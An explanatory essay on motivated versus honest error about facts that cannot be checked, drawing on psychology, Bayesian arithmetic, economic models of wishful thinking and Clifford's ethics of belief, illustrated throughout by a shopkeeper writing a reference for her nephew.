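# Motivated and honest error about facts that cannot be observed

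## What motivated error is, and what makes a fact unobservable

A false belief is an honest error if the evidence misled the person, or if they reasoned badly from it while trying to get the answer right. It is a motivated error if they would not have reached it without wanting to believe it. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have all studied the difference, which is harder to detect than it sounds, especially where nothing will ever happen to expose the mistake.

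Suppose a retiring shopkeeper has to write a reference for her assistant. The new employer, in another country, wants to know whether he would steal from an unwatched till. A camera has hung over her till for the whole year he has worked there, he has always known about it, and no money has gone missing. She writes that he is trustworthy and would never steal. She is wrong. He left the till alone because of the camera, and she will never hear how he behaves in the new job.

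She could have come to write that sentence in either way. Perhaps she went through the year's takings, found them in order, and didn't think that a careful thief would have left the same takings. Or perhaps the assistant is her nephew and she badly wants him to get the job. She has the same records, but if he had been a stranger she would have thought of the camera at once. The letter is the same word for word in both cases, so the new employer could study it and the records for a month and still not know how she came to write it.

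### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

The usual vocabulary comes from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, counted as a motive any wish or preference about how a piece of reasoning turns out. She distinguished the accuracy motive, the wish to be right whatever the answer is, from the directional motive, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. One person can have both at once. The shopkeeper, for example, may sincerely want to write a truthful reference and also want her nephew hired. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, therefore treat the two motives as separate quantities, and use "motivated reasoning" only for cases where the directional motive is strong and outweighs the accuracy motive.

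Experimenters strengthen the accuracy motive by giving subjects more reason to avoid mistakes without making any answer more attractive. For example, they might tell subjects to expect to justify their judgments to other people. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, people under such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The instruction had no effect when the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave it after subjects had already seen the evidence. People who want to be right can still make honest errors, even when they think hard. In one experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, subjects who expected to justify themselves thought harder but did worse, because they let irrelevant details about a person make their predictions less extreme.

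On Kunda's account, people with a directional motive, a wish to reach a particular conclusion, try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer rather than simply adopting the conclusion. The wish biases their search for support by affecting which memories come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. The reasons they find are often real, but they don't notice that they would have found different ones had they wanted the opposite conclusion. Kunda uses an existing term for this, the "illusion of objectivity". In one of the more direct tests, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some subjects that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was, then asked for memories bearing on the trait. The subjects who now wanted to be introverts produced more introverted memories, and produced them earlier.

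The same research shows that this effect is limited, since in all conditions the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a dull task to someone else as very enjoyable. Those people later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, where the starting point was about −0.45. Their ratings rose, but stayed far below what they had told the other person. So people believe what they want only as far as they can put together a reasonable-looking case for it. Kunda admits that this pattern is indirect evidence for a biased search of memory, since it could also come from a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one. Either way, existing knowledge limits how far people can believe what they want, and a person who knows little that counts against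 a conclusion can easily find a respectable justification for it.

### Lies, self-deception and plain mistakes

If the shopkeeper suspects her nephew and writes the letter anyway, she is lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A sincere statement is therefore not a lie even if it is false, and a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by sending them to the cemetery to look for a comrade he thinks is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. Lying differs from everything else in this subject because a liar need not be in error about anything.

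Self-deception means coming to hold a belief because one wants it, without seeing that this is the reason. Philosophers agree on little beyond some such minimum. The older view modelled it on one person deceiving another, so the self-deceiver knows the truth and sets out to believe the opposite. It is puzzling how anyone could believe a thing and its denial at once, or fall for a trick while planning it. Many philosophers have therefore dropped the requirement of intention, of hidden knowledge, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) illustrates this with Allison, who believes against most of her evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Her wish or fear leads her to misread the evidence, and that is enough to make her belief something other than "an innocent mistake", even if she doesn't intend to fool herself or secretly know better.

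Alfred Mele, who gives the most detailed version of this view, lists conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception. They include that the belief is false, that a motive biases how the person treats the relevant data, that this biased treatment causes the belief, and that the data the person has favour the opposite conclusion. Allison meets these conditions, but the shopkeeper does not meet the last one, because her records would look the same whether or not her nephew was a thief. She could still be self-deceived, since Mele's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But "motivated error" is the more useful term for facts that nobody can check, because it requires only that the belief be false or badly supported and that the person would not have reached it without the wish.

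Other biases don't come from a wish. The best-known example is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose a disease affects 15 percent of people, and a test is right 80 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Of every 1,000 people, 150 are sick and 120 of them test positive, while 850 are healthy and 170 of them test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 41 percent chance of being sick (120 out of 290), but the common wrong answer is 80 percent.

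In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave laboratory subjects a neutrally worded version of this problem, and more than half started with beliefs that matched the mistake. They had no apparent reason to want the answer to be 80 percent. The subjects then went through 200 rounds and saw the true answer after each, but their average estimate after a positive signal fell only from 64 to 54 percent. A second group, which never received the 15 and 80 percent figures and had to learn from outcomes alone, did better, ending at 46 percent. Confidence was part of what held the first group back. When the experimenters told subjects after round one that their answer was wrong, the average ended at 43 percent. Confidence also made people stop looking at outcomes sooner. In a variant where subjects could lock in an answer early, only half of those with the figures chose to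 watch more than 20 rounds, compared with 94 percent of those without. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports the same mistake, base-rate neglect, in varying degrees in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios.

Stubbornness, overconfidence and a lack of interest in new data are not enough to diagnose motivated error, because Esponda and colleagues found all three in people who had no cherished belief to protect.

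The clearest case is honest error from poor evidence. If a faulty till had silently dropped some sales from its records, the shopkeeper could have reasoned perfectly and still been wrong. According to Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013), calling someone self-deceived implies that the false belief does not come merely from stupidity or missing information. Van Leeuwen's example is a businesswoman who can see signs that her company will fail, but insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan on that basis. Someone whose accountant had hidden the losses would be making an honest error, and so would a subject who neglected the base rate.

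### Expecting a conclusion and wanting it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give weight to, evidence that fits a hypothesis one is already considering. People can show it without wanting the hypothesis to be true. Snyder and Cantor had subjects read a long account of a woman's behaviour. Days later, they asked some subjects whether she would suit a job for an extravert, and others whether she would suit one for an introvert. Each group recalled more facts in favour of the job it had been asked about and judged her better suited to it, though no subject had a stake in the answer.

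Expectation and desire can conflict. A patient who is convinced that a lump is cancer will, through confirmation bias, find more and more signs of cancer, while the wish to be healthy favours the opposite conclusion. Far more often the two agree, because people tend to expect what they want. Explanations based on expectation and on desire then predict the same behaviour, so observing the behaviour cannot show which is correct, a problem Hutmacher and colleagues describe as observational equivalence. Critics in the 1970s used this point to argue that prior beliefs alone could account for every supposed case of motivated reasoning. Kunda's reply relies heavily on physiological evidence. People who freely choose to argue for a view they reject usually shift their own opinion towards it afterwards, but the shift disappeared when experimenters gave them a tranquilizer. This suggests that the shift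 depends on being upset, which a purely intellectual process should not.

That is decent evidence that motives have an effect, but it is less clear what the effect is. Kunda raises the possibility that a wish only determines which question a person starts with. The aunt asks herself "Is he trustworthy?" where a stranger might have asked "Could he be stealing?", and she then looks for evidence that confirms the idea she is testing, as people ordinarily do. If so, an honest reasoner might also take every step after the first. The error is still motivated, because without the wish she would have started with a different question, but an observer who checked her reasoning line by line would find nothing unusual in it. Kunda also allows that a wish may do more, such as keeping a person asking new questions until one gives the answer they want, and leaves the matter open.

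### Four ways a fact can escape checking

An unobservable fact is one that the believer does not expect any later observation to settle. At the opposite extreme, the believer expects an observation to settle the fact almost immediately. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that there is no use in believing oneself a gifted athlete if the first attempt to prove it will show otherwise. The resolution is the moment when the believer learns the truth. For the athlete, it comes within minutes, and expecting it may be enough to restrain the belief. Facts range by degrees between these two extremes.

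- **The truth comes late.** The businesswoman will find out whether her company was recovering, but only after she has borrowed the money. This is the mildest case, and strictly speaking the fact is observable. The belief has simply done its damage by then.
- **The truth never reaches the believer.** A doctor in an emergency department sends a patient home with indigestion. The patient has a heart attack that night and goes to a different hospital. The answer exists, in somebody else's files, and a third party could look it up. The doctor goes on thinking it was indigestion.
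- **The terms are too vague for anything to refute the claim.** Most people think themselves above average in sensitivity, and each can be right by their own definition of it. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, whose work Kunda reviews, found that people flatter themselves more on ambiguous traits like this than on clear-cut ones, and less once they have to use a specific definition.
- **The evidence looks the same whether the claim is true or false.** This is the shopkeeper's position. Her claim is clear enough, and she has a year of data, but a trustworthy assistant and a careful thief both leave the till alone under a camera.

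A fact can be unobservable in more than one of these ways at once. The shopkeeper's evidence is uninformative, and she will also never learn the truth. The remedies differ. When the truth is late, we can wait for it. We can resolve the second kind by calling the other hospital, and the third by supplying a definition. More data of the same sort doesn't help with the fourth, as a little arithmetic shows.

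### Bayes' rule, and evidence that cannot move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which a piece of evidence should change the mind of someone who only wants the truth. It takes two inputs. The prior is the probability the person gives the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (A "likelihood", as Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses the word, is the probability of the evidence according to one hypothesis, so the ratio compares two of them.) With the prior written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

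odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the disease example, the odds of being sick start at 15 to 85. Sick people test positive 80 percent of the time and healthy people 20 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 60 to 85, or 60 chances in 145, which is the same 41 percent as before.

Now suppose the manufacturer ships a bad batch of tests, which come up positive for 80 percent of sick people and 80 percent of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a positive result leaves the odds at 15 to 85 and the probability that the patient is sick at 15 percent. Repeating the test on the same patient doesn't help, because each result multiplies the odds by 1.

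The shopkeeper's records are a bit better than the bad batch, at least at first. If 90 of 100 assistants are trustworthy, 5 are clumsy thieves and 5 are careful thieves, a year under the camera will expose the clumsy ones. Of the 95 assistants with clean records, 5 would still steal from an unwatched till, so the risk has fallen from 10 percent to a little over 5 percent. Ten more years of clean footage would not lower it further, because careful thieves and trustworthy assistants are equally likely to produce clean footage (a likelihood ratio of 1).

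From that point on, an honest believer's opinion stays the same. Two honest people who began with different priors will keep disagreeing, and neither can use the footage to correct the other. Hutmacher and colleagues note that relying on earlier beliefs is only as rational as the way a person acquired them, and an aunt's opinion of her nephew is unlikely to be a reliable source. If her confidence keeps rising with each clean month, she has made a mistake, but the rise would look the same whether she made it out of affection or because, like the honest shopkeeper, she overlooked the camera.

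The shopkeeper's letter of reference is like a small, informal safety case. Engineers and regulators use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually has a stake in the conclusion. So do the AI developers who now use safety cases to argue that a model lacks some property no one can observe directly. A critical reader looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if left unanswered. One defeater for the shopkeeper's letter is that her nephew knew about the camera.

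## Formal models: why motives gain force without feedback, and why behaviour hides them

The shopkeeper benefits from believing in her nephew, and since she will never hear about the other till, being wrong has very little consequence for her. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of trade-off. In their models, people value a belief for its own sake or for what it leads them to do, but lose something when it departs from the evidence. This explains why a wish should have more influence when no feedback is coming. The models also imply that someone who watches how a person responds to evidence may be unable to detect the wish.

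### What a welcome belief is worth, and what it costs

In standard economic theory, people have no reason to hold false beliefs, because they use probabilities only to make choices, and wrong probabilities lead to worse choices. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, changed one assumption by supposing that people also enjoy good things in advance, so someone who expects to be rich next year is happier this year. Overrating the chance of a good outcome then brings pleasure now but does harm later, because people act on the same belief they enjoy. In the model, someone who feels sure of being rich tomorrow can't save like someone who has doubts. People hold whichever beliefs make them happiest on average over a lifetime, with the average calculated from the true probabilities.

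Suppose an investor splits her money between a safe asset and a risky one, and spends the proceeds a year later. Half her wellbeing comes from looking forward to the proceeds and half from the proceeds themselves. If she starts with accurate beliefs and the best portfolio for them, and then becomes slightly more optimistic, her pleasure in anticipation grows in proportion to the optimism. Her portfolio hardly worsens, because small changes make very little difference near the best choice, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill barely lowers you. So a little optimism usually leaves her better off. More optimism does increasing damage, until the extra pleasure no longer makes up for the loss.

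Brunnermeier and Parker find that beliefs depart furthest from the truth when mistakes do the believer little harm. The shopkeeper's mistake does her none, since the new employer bears any loss, so in the basic model she could become certain of her nephew's honesty. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that other things may restrain real beliefs, and suggest adding a penalty for large departures from reality. The investor in their model doesn't know that her beliefs are biased. On one reading, all of the bias is in her prior, and she responds to later news exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

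In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2002 model, confidence is instead useful because of what it gets people to do. Someone who tends to abandon hard projects may do better by overrating their ability, because a realistic view would lead them to give up too soon. But they also take on projects they should have left alone. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, with imperfect memory. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes the main mechanism in Bénabou and Tirole's papers as the suppression of unpleasant information. For example, a student who forgets a bad mark goes on studying.

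Bénabou and Tirole's 2016 survey of the field separates beliefs that people enjoy from beliefs that help them act. The distinction matters for facts that nobody can check. Believing in her own ability may help a student pass, so she can have good reason to be somewhat overconfident even though the exam will test that belief. The shopkeeper's opinion doesn't affect whether her nephew steals, so if it is useful to her, it is because it lets her write the letter with a clear conscience.

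Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, leave out the cost of future mistakes altogether. People in their model care about how the future looks to them now, and pay only for believing something implausible. The cost rises with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the believed and the honest probability of each outcome, then average these using the believed probabilities. The best belief turns out to have a simple form:

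believed probability of an outcome ∝ honest probability × e^(θ × how good the outcome is)

The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number θ measures how easily the person can manipulate their own beliefs, and at θ = 0 they can't do it at all.

One of Caplin and Leahy's examples is about procrastination. A person can do a chore today, with a disutility of 1, or wait. If they are free tomorrow, they will do it then, with a disutility of 0.5. If they are busy, they will have to do it the day after, with a disutility of 2. Both are equally likely, so waiting has an expected disutility of 1.25, and an accurate person does the chore today. With θ = 1, a wishful thinker puts the chance of being free tomorrow at 82 percent, calculates the expected disutility of waiting as 0.77, and waits. The wish has multiplied the odds of being free, which were even, by about 4.5.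 We can call this multiplier the wish's motive factor.

A wish changes a belief most when the evidence leaves the question open. A motive factor of 4 raises a probability of 33 percent to 67 percent, but it raises 1 percent to only about 4 percent and can't add much to 99 percent. It has no effect on the probability of something the person knows to be impossible.

Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker also prefers to learn the truth later, because uncertainty makes it possible to keep believing the wish. So people with a stake in an answer may put off checking it, as well as taking advantage of facts that happen to be hard to check.

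### An illustration with numbers

The illustration here of how much difference the prospect of feedback should make is simpler than the published models, but it uses the same ingredients. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), for instance, people choose a belief by weighing the benefit of thinking that things are good against a wish to be accurate.

Suppose the shopkeeper's evidence supports a probability *p* that her nephew is trustworthy, and she ends up believing a probability *q*. The benefit she gets from the belief is *vq*, where *v* is the strength of her wish. The price depends on three things:

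- *r*, the chance of resolution, meaning the chance that she will one day learn the truth;
- *k*, the cost to her of being found wrong;
- *m*, the mental cost of holding a belief that her evidence doesn't support.

She ends up with whatever belief makes this as large as possible:

vq − (rk + m)(q − p)²

The square makes small distortions cheap and large ones expensive. Raising *q* a little brings her extra benefit at the rate *v*, and extra cost at the rate 2(rk + m)(q − p). She stops where these are equal, which gives

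q = p + v / (2(rk + m))

unless that comes to more than 1, in which case she is certain. Let *p* be 0.6, *v* 0.1, *k* 1 and *m* 0.25. These values are invented.

| Chance that she will learn the truth (*r*) | What she believes (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.80 |

Her evidence and her wish are the same in every row, but she overrates her nephew by 4 percentage points if she is sure to find out and by 20 if she is sure she won't. Someone with no wish (*v* = 0) would hold a belief of 0.6 in every row.

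Only the mental cost *m* restrains her in the last row. Kunda found that people need a respectable-looking case for what they want to believe, so *m* may partly reflect how hard that case is to build. Differences in *m*, including those due to how scrupulous a person is, matter most when the person will not learn the truth. Suppose the shopkeeper knows so little about her nephew that *m* is half as large. Her belief stays at about 0.64 if she is sure to learn the truth, but rises from 0.80 to complete certainty if she is sure not to.

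The same numbers show why she might avoid finding out. At the best available belief, benefit minus cost is 0.062 when resolution is certain and 0.070 when it is impossible, so she would give up a little to keep the question unresolved.

The prospect of resolution can also make a belief less enjoyable. It is hard to enjoy thinking you're a gifted athlete on the morning of a race, even if losing would have no consequences. In the formula, *v* falls as *r* rises. If certainty of resolution halved *v* to 0.05, the shopkeeper's belief in the first row would drop from 0.64 to 0.62. Both effects would make people more realistic when they expect to learn the truth, so observing this change wouldn't show which effect was responsible.

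Some beliefs, however, are pleasant only because an outcome is coming. People who buy lottery tickets like to imagine winning, but they would have nothing to look forward to if there were never a draw. For hopes of this kind, removing the outcome might also remove the motive. The argument that wishes gain force without feedback applies best to beliefs that are comforting or convenient whatever happens next, such as the belief that one's nephew is honest or one's work is safe.

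### Thin evidence, and beliefs that bend to fit

Feedback is one restraint on a wish, and the evidence a person already has is another. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models someone settling on a best guess about a quantity, such as a politician's performance. They want the guess to be plausible in the light of the evidence, and they also want it to be high. When the honest belief is a bell curve, the cost of inaccuracy is a squared distance like the one in the illustration, divided by twice the curve's variance (a measure of how spread out it is). If the wish has the same strength *v* at every level, maximising gives

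best guess = honest average + v × variance

If more data cuts the variance to a quarter, the distortion also falls to a quarter, even though the person's wishes stay the same. If more data is uninformative about a fact, neither the variance nor the distortion changes.

A wish about one thing can also distort beliefs about others. In one of Little's examples, a newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes her has no particular feelings about the newspaper, but he concludes that it is biased because the story may then be false. The shopkeeper might do the same if her till came up short one evening. She doesn't care whether the till is accurate, but deciding that it miscounts would let her explain the shortfall and still believe her nephew is honest. This makes the wish harder to spot, because a reviewer looking for bias would probably not start with her opinion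 of the till.

### Belief as an unconscious bet

The models so far let people adjust a belief by degrees. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, instead treats a belief as an unconscious decision to accept one hypothesis rather than another. Rigoli likens this decision to the wager of the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that a person unsure whether God exists should compare what they would gain or lose by believing if God exists and if God does not. The possibility of endless happiness in heaven then decides the matter in favour of believing, however doubtful God's existence may be. Pascal meant this as advice, but Rigoli suggests that people already form ordinary beliefs in something like this way.

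In the model, the mind first combines prior and evidence by Bayes' rule to get honest probabilities. It then works out the average value of accepting each hypothesis, weighting the value if the hypothesis is true and the value if it is false by their probabilities. In Rigoli's example, someone's evidence implies only a 20 percent probability that climate change is real. Accepting it is worth 10 to them if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the average value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an average value of 2, they will consciously believe in climate change, even though their evidence counts against it. Their confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6.

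In this scheme, again with invented values, trusting her nephew is worth 6 to the shopkeeper if he is honest, and −10 if he steals and she hears of it. Doubting him is worth 0 either way. If the probability that he is honest is 0.6, trusting him has an average value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4, so she doubts him. If no news can ever reach her, trusting him is worth 6 whether he steals or not, so she trusts him. She would do so even if the probability were 0.1, because it no longer affects the average value. Her belief therefore does not depend on the evidence at all, whereas in the earlier illustration it rose without feedback but still depended on *p*.

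That result holds only if she places no value on being right for its own sake. Rigoli models a wish to be accurate as extra value for accepting a true hypothesis, and if that extra value is large enough, the evidence matters again. Rigoli also caps values, so an offer of a billion dollars would not make someone believe that Putin is president of the United States.

The wager model differs from the others in what counts as a motive. Merely liking a hypothesis has no effect on belief. If the nephew's honesty would please the shopkeeper just as much whether she believed in it or not, the pleasure adds equally to the value of trusting him and of doubting him, so it cancels out. The motive comes from how bad each possible mistake would be, and it can push people towards unwelcome beliefs. Missing a real cancer is worse than worrying about an imaginary one, so Rigoli expects people to overestimate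 their risk of cancer, whereas a model that builds the wish to be healthy into the prior predicts that they will underestimate it.

Rigoli reads the evidence as favouring the wager. Studies of whether people overrate the chance of things they want have produced mixed results. There are fewer studies of cases where one error would be worse than the other, but their results have been more consistent. In one, Harris and colleagues asked people how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. Estimates were higher when the child's father could respond to the estimate by putting up a fence. But a high estimate could get the fence built, so participants had a reason to give one whether or not they believed it.

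### How a wish can pass for a prior

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proved that, under one natural model of motives, we cannot detect motivated reasoning by giving people evidence and blaming their wishes whenever their beliefs move less than Bayes' rule requires. In this model, everyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who has no such motive but starts from a different prior and ends up with identical beliefs after any evidence.

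The proof makes three assumptions. First, people read the evidence correctly, so they have the honest answer as a benchmark. Second, they incur a penalty for departing from that answer, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in Caplin and Leahy's model. Third, their wishes are about which of the possible facts is true, and the strength of those wishes doesn't change as evidence comes in.

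Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets out the steps. Call the honest probability of each possibility *pᵢ*, the believed probability *qᵢ*, and the strength of the wish for it *vᵢ*. The person chooses the believed probabilities, which must add up to 1, to maximise

Σ vᵢqᵢ − Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

At the best choice, moving a sliver of probability from one possibility to another must bring no gain. That requires vᵢ − log(qᵢ / pᵢ) to be the same for every possibility, which means that each *qᵢ* is proportional to pᵢ × e^(vᵢ). But *pᵢ* is itself the result of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a likelihood. With two possibilities, the whole thing in odds is

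believed odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, we can multiply the prior odds by the motive factor first. The formula is then Bayes' rule for an honest person whose prior odds equal that product.

Suppose the shopkeeper's unmotivated prior odds that her nephew is honest are 1 to 1, and her wish has a motive factor of 4. A neighbour with no stake has prior odds of 4 to 1, because four in five of the young people he has employed were honest. Both then hear a rumour of past theft that is half as likely to arise about an honest person as about a thief. The shopkeeper's odds become 1 × ½ × 4, or 2 to 1. The neighbour's become 4 × ½, also 2 to 1. They would also agree after any other evidence.

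| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Shopkeeper | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 to 1 | 4 × 5 = 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 × 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2 to 1 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1 |
| 1/10 | 1 × 1/10 × 4 = 2 to 5 | 4 × 1/10 = 2 to 5 |

Asking their opinions before the rumour arrives doesn't help, because the shopkeeper would sincerely answer 80 percent, just like her neighbour. Little points out that a wish enters the calculation the same way evidence does. Her wish has the same effect as a good reference that honest people are four times as likely to receive as dishonest people.

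Little concludes that comparing how groups with different loyalties respond to the same information cannot show that either group is reasoning from a motive, and that showing a group's responses fit Bayes' rule under some prior does not rule out a motive. So a developer accused of wishful thinking does not refute the charge by pointing out that a rational person could have reached the same conclusion.

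The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, and it fails under the squared cost used in the earlier illustration. When there is no chance of resolution, the shopkeeper adds 20 percentage points to whatever her evidence supports. Going from 60 to 80 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but going from 10 to 30 percent multiplies them by about 3.9, and no single prior would produce both. An observer who knew exactly what each piece of evidence was worth could therefore detect her bias.

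A wish may also change how people interpret evidence. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, model voters whose loyalties weaken the link between a politician's performance and their beliefs about her. In a second version of Caplin and Leahy's model, people distort their interpretation of each signal and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the distorted version. An outsider who knew what the signals meant would see these people as irrational.

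Outside a laboratory, an observer usually doesn't know how strong the evidence was. If the shopkeeper shrugs off the rumour, she may be protecting her nephew, or she may have good reason to distrust the person who spread it. Little and Nunnari make the general point that even someone who knows what a person believed before and after seeing the evidence cannot judge the change without knowing the evidence's strength. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, likewise stress that measuring a bias requires a model of the best possible answer.

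### Overconfidence without a motive

In 2011 the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that most people in a perfectly rational population can rate themselves above average, a pattern well known as a sign of wishful thinking.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new drivers, 50 are good and 50 are bad, but none of them know which they are. In their first year, 10 percent of the good drivers and 50 percent of the bad ones have an accident. That leaves 70 drivers with clean records, 45 good and 25 bad. Each of the 70 should put the chance of being a good driver at 45 in 70, or 64 percent. So 70 percent of the drivers think they are probably in the better half, and all of them have reasoned correctly. The other 30 should put their chance at 17 percent, and the average over all 100 is exactly 50 percent.

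In *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues build on theoretical work about the better-than-average effect to study experimentally how people update their beliefs. Counting how many people rate themselves above average is not enough to show that they are biased.

A record of outcomes would settle the question for the drivers. If we tested all 70 who said 64 percent, about 45 should turn out to be good drivers. If only 30 did, their estimates were too high. The same check could distinguish the shopkeeper from her neighbour. Suppose each judged 100 people to be 80 percent likely to be honest, and we later learned how those people behaved. If 80 of the people the neighbour judged turned out honest, but only 50 of those the shopkeeper judged did, his prior was sound and hers was not. A single case would show little, because someone who says 80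 percent should be wrong one time in five.

Even a long record shows only that a prior was wrong, which can be an honest mistake. The neighbour, for example, might have been lucky in the people he employed. A stronger sign of a motive would be errors that consistently favour whatever the person has a stake in, such as inflated estimates for relatives but accurate ones for strangers.

When a fact cannot be observed, there is no record to consult, and time alone does not correct a motivated belief. Little and Nunnari note that a motive which affects only a person's prior does less harm in the long run, because people with different motives eventually agree as information accumulates. Ten independent rumours, each with a likelihood ratio of ½, would bring the shopkeeper's probability down to about 0.4 percent, even with her motive factor of 4, and an honest person with the same even prior would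 be at 0.1 percent. But ten more years of footage with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave her at 80 percent and the honest person at 50, because evidence that favours neither side does not reduce the effect of her motive.

### What can break the equivalence

There are ways round the theorem, and each works by fixing or changing something that ordinary life leaves uncontrolled.

An experimenter can fix the strength of the evidence. If subjects know that a message is true two times in three, Bayes' rule determines how far they should shift their odds, so anyone who shifts less for bad news than for good is letting their wishes distort how they read the evidence. This test misses the shopkeeper as the theorem describes her, because she correctly moves from 4:1 to 2:1 on hearing the rumour. To detect her bias, the experimenter must also fix the starting odds, for example by drawing the right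 answer from an urn that everyone knows is half red and half blue. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses a neater method, in which the messages should leave a rational person's trust in their source unchanged.

Random assignment fixes the starting odds without an urn. An experimenter could toss a coin for each of 200 strangers to decide who is promised a bonus if the nephew gets the job. The toss carries no information about his honesty, and the two groups start with the same priors on average. If the group promised a bonus ends up thinking better of him, the bonus must be the reason. The experimenter doesn't need to know whether he is honest, which makes this method especially useful for facts that can't be observed. However, it can show only that a motive affected the group, not which members it affected. Outside the experiment, stakes aren't assigned at random. An aunt has a stake in her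 nephew and also knows things about him that strangers don't.

Changing the order of information can test for motivated error, because an honest person reaches the same conclusion whichever piece comes first. Little and Nunnari suppose that people are more likely to ignore an unwelcome fact if they already know that it is unwelcome. If the shopkeeper reads about the rumour in an anonymous file and learns only afterwards that the file is her nephew's, she has already taken in the rumour and ends at 2 to 1. If she learns whose file it is first, she may skip over the rumour and stay at 4 to 1. The test relies on people not reconsidering what they have read. It also can't detect a wish that simply multiplies the odds by 4, because 4 × ½ and ½ × 4 are the same.

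Little and Nunnari say a wish of that kind is nearly impossible to detect with any design, because every response to evidence still looks normal. That seems too pessimistic, since an experimenter can still change the wish itself, as the coin toss does, or what restrains it.

The last method does the second of these by changing the prospect of resolution. If the squared cost in the earlier illustration is replaced with the one in Little's theorem, still weighted by rk + m, the motive factor becomes e^(v/(rk + m)). With *k* at 1 and *m* at 0.25, as before, a wish strong enough to give a factor of 4 when there is no chance of resolution gives only about 1.3 when resolution is certain. Suppose the shopkeeper and her neighbour learn, after the rumour, that they will definitely find out the truth about the nephew next year. The neighbour has no reason to change his mind and stays at 67 percent,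 but the shopkeeper drops to about 40 percent. They agreed after every possible piece of evidence, and now they disagree, although the announcement contained no information about the nephew.

Expecting an answer might also make an honest person think harder, which can change a belief. A comparison group with no stake would show how much of the drop came from harder thinking. A larger difficulty is that the method works only for facts that somebody can reveal. The economist Christoph Drobner could vary whether subjects expected to learn their intelligence test results because he had them. If nobody can ever reveal a fact, an experimenter can't promise subjects the answer and has to argue from cases like Drobner's.

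## Philosophical arguments: what a motive does to justification, and whether people can judge their own

Philosophers have argued about whether the shopkeeper was wrong to believe in her nephew if a wish produced that belief, and whether she should trust it less once she learns of the wish. They can argue about both without knowing whether he steals. When no later event will test a belief, how the person came to hold it may be all that anyone can judge.

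### The shipowner

The usual starting point is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, which describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

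Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths, even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. If the ship had been sound and had completed this voyage and many more, Clifford says, the owner would have been just as guilty and "would only have been not found out". This verdict depends only on how the owner came by his belief, so we could judge the shopkeeper in the same way without learning anything about her nephew.

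Clifford's other case involves prejudice and passion rather than money or comfort. Some islanders, convinced by these feelings, accuse members of a religious group of stealing children from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the accusers could easily have obtained. Clifford says the accusers would be no more honourable if a better investigation later proved them right.

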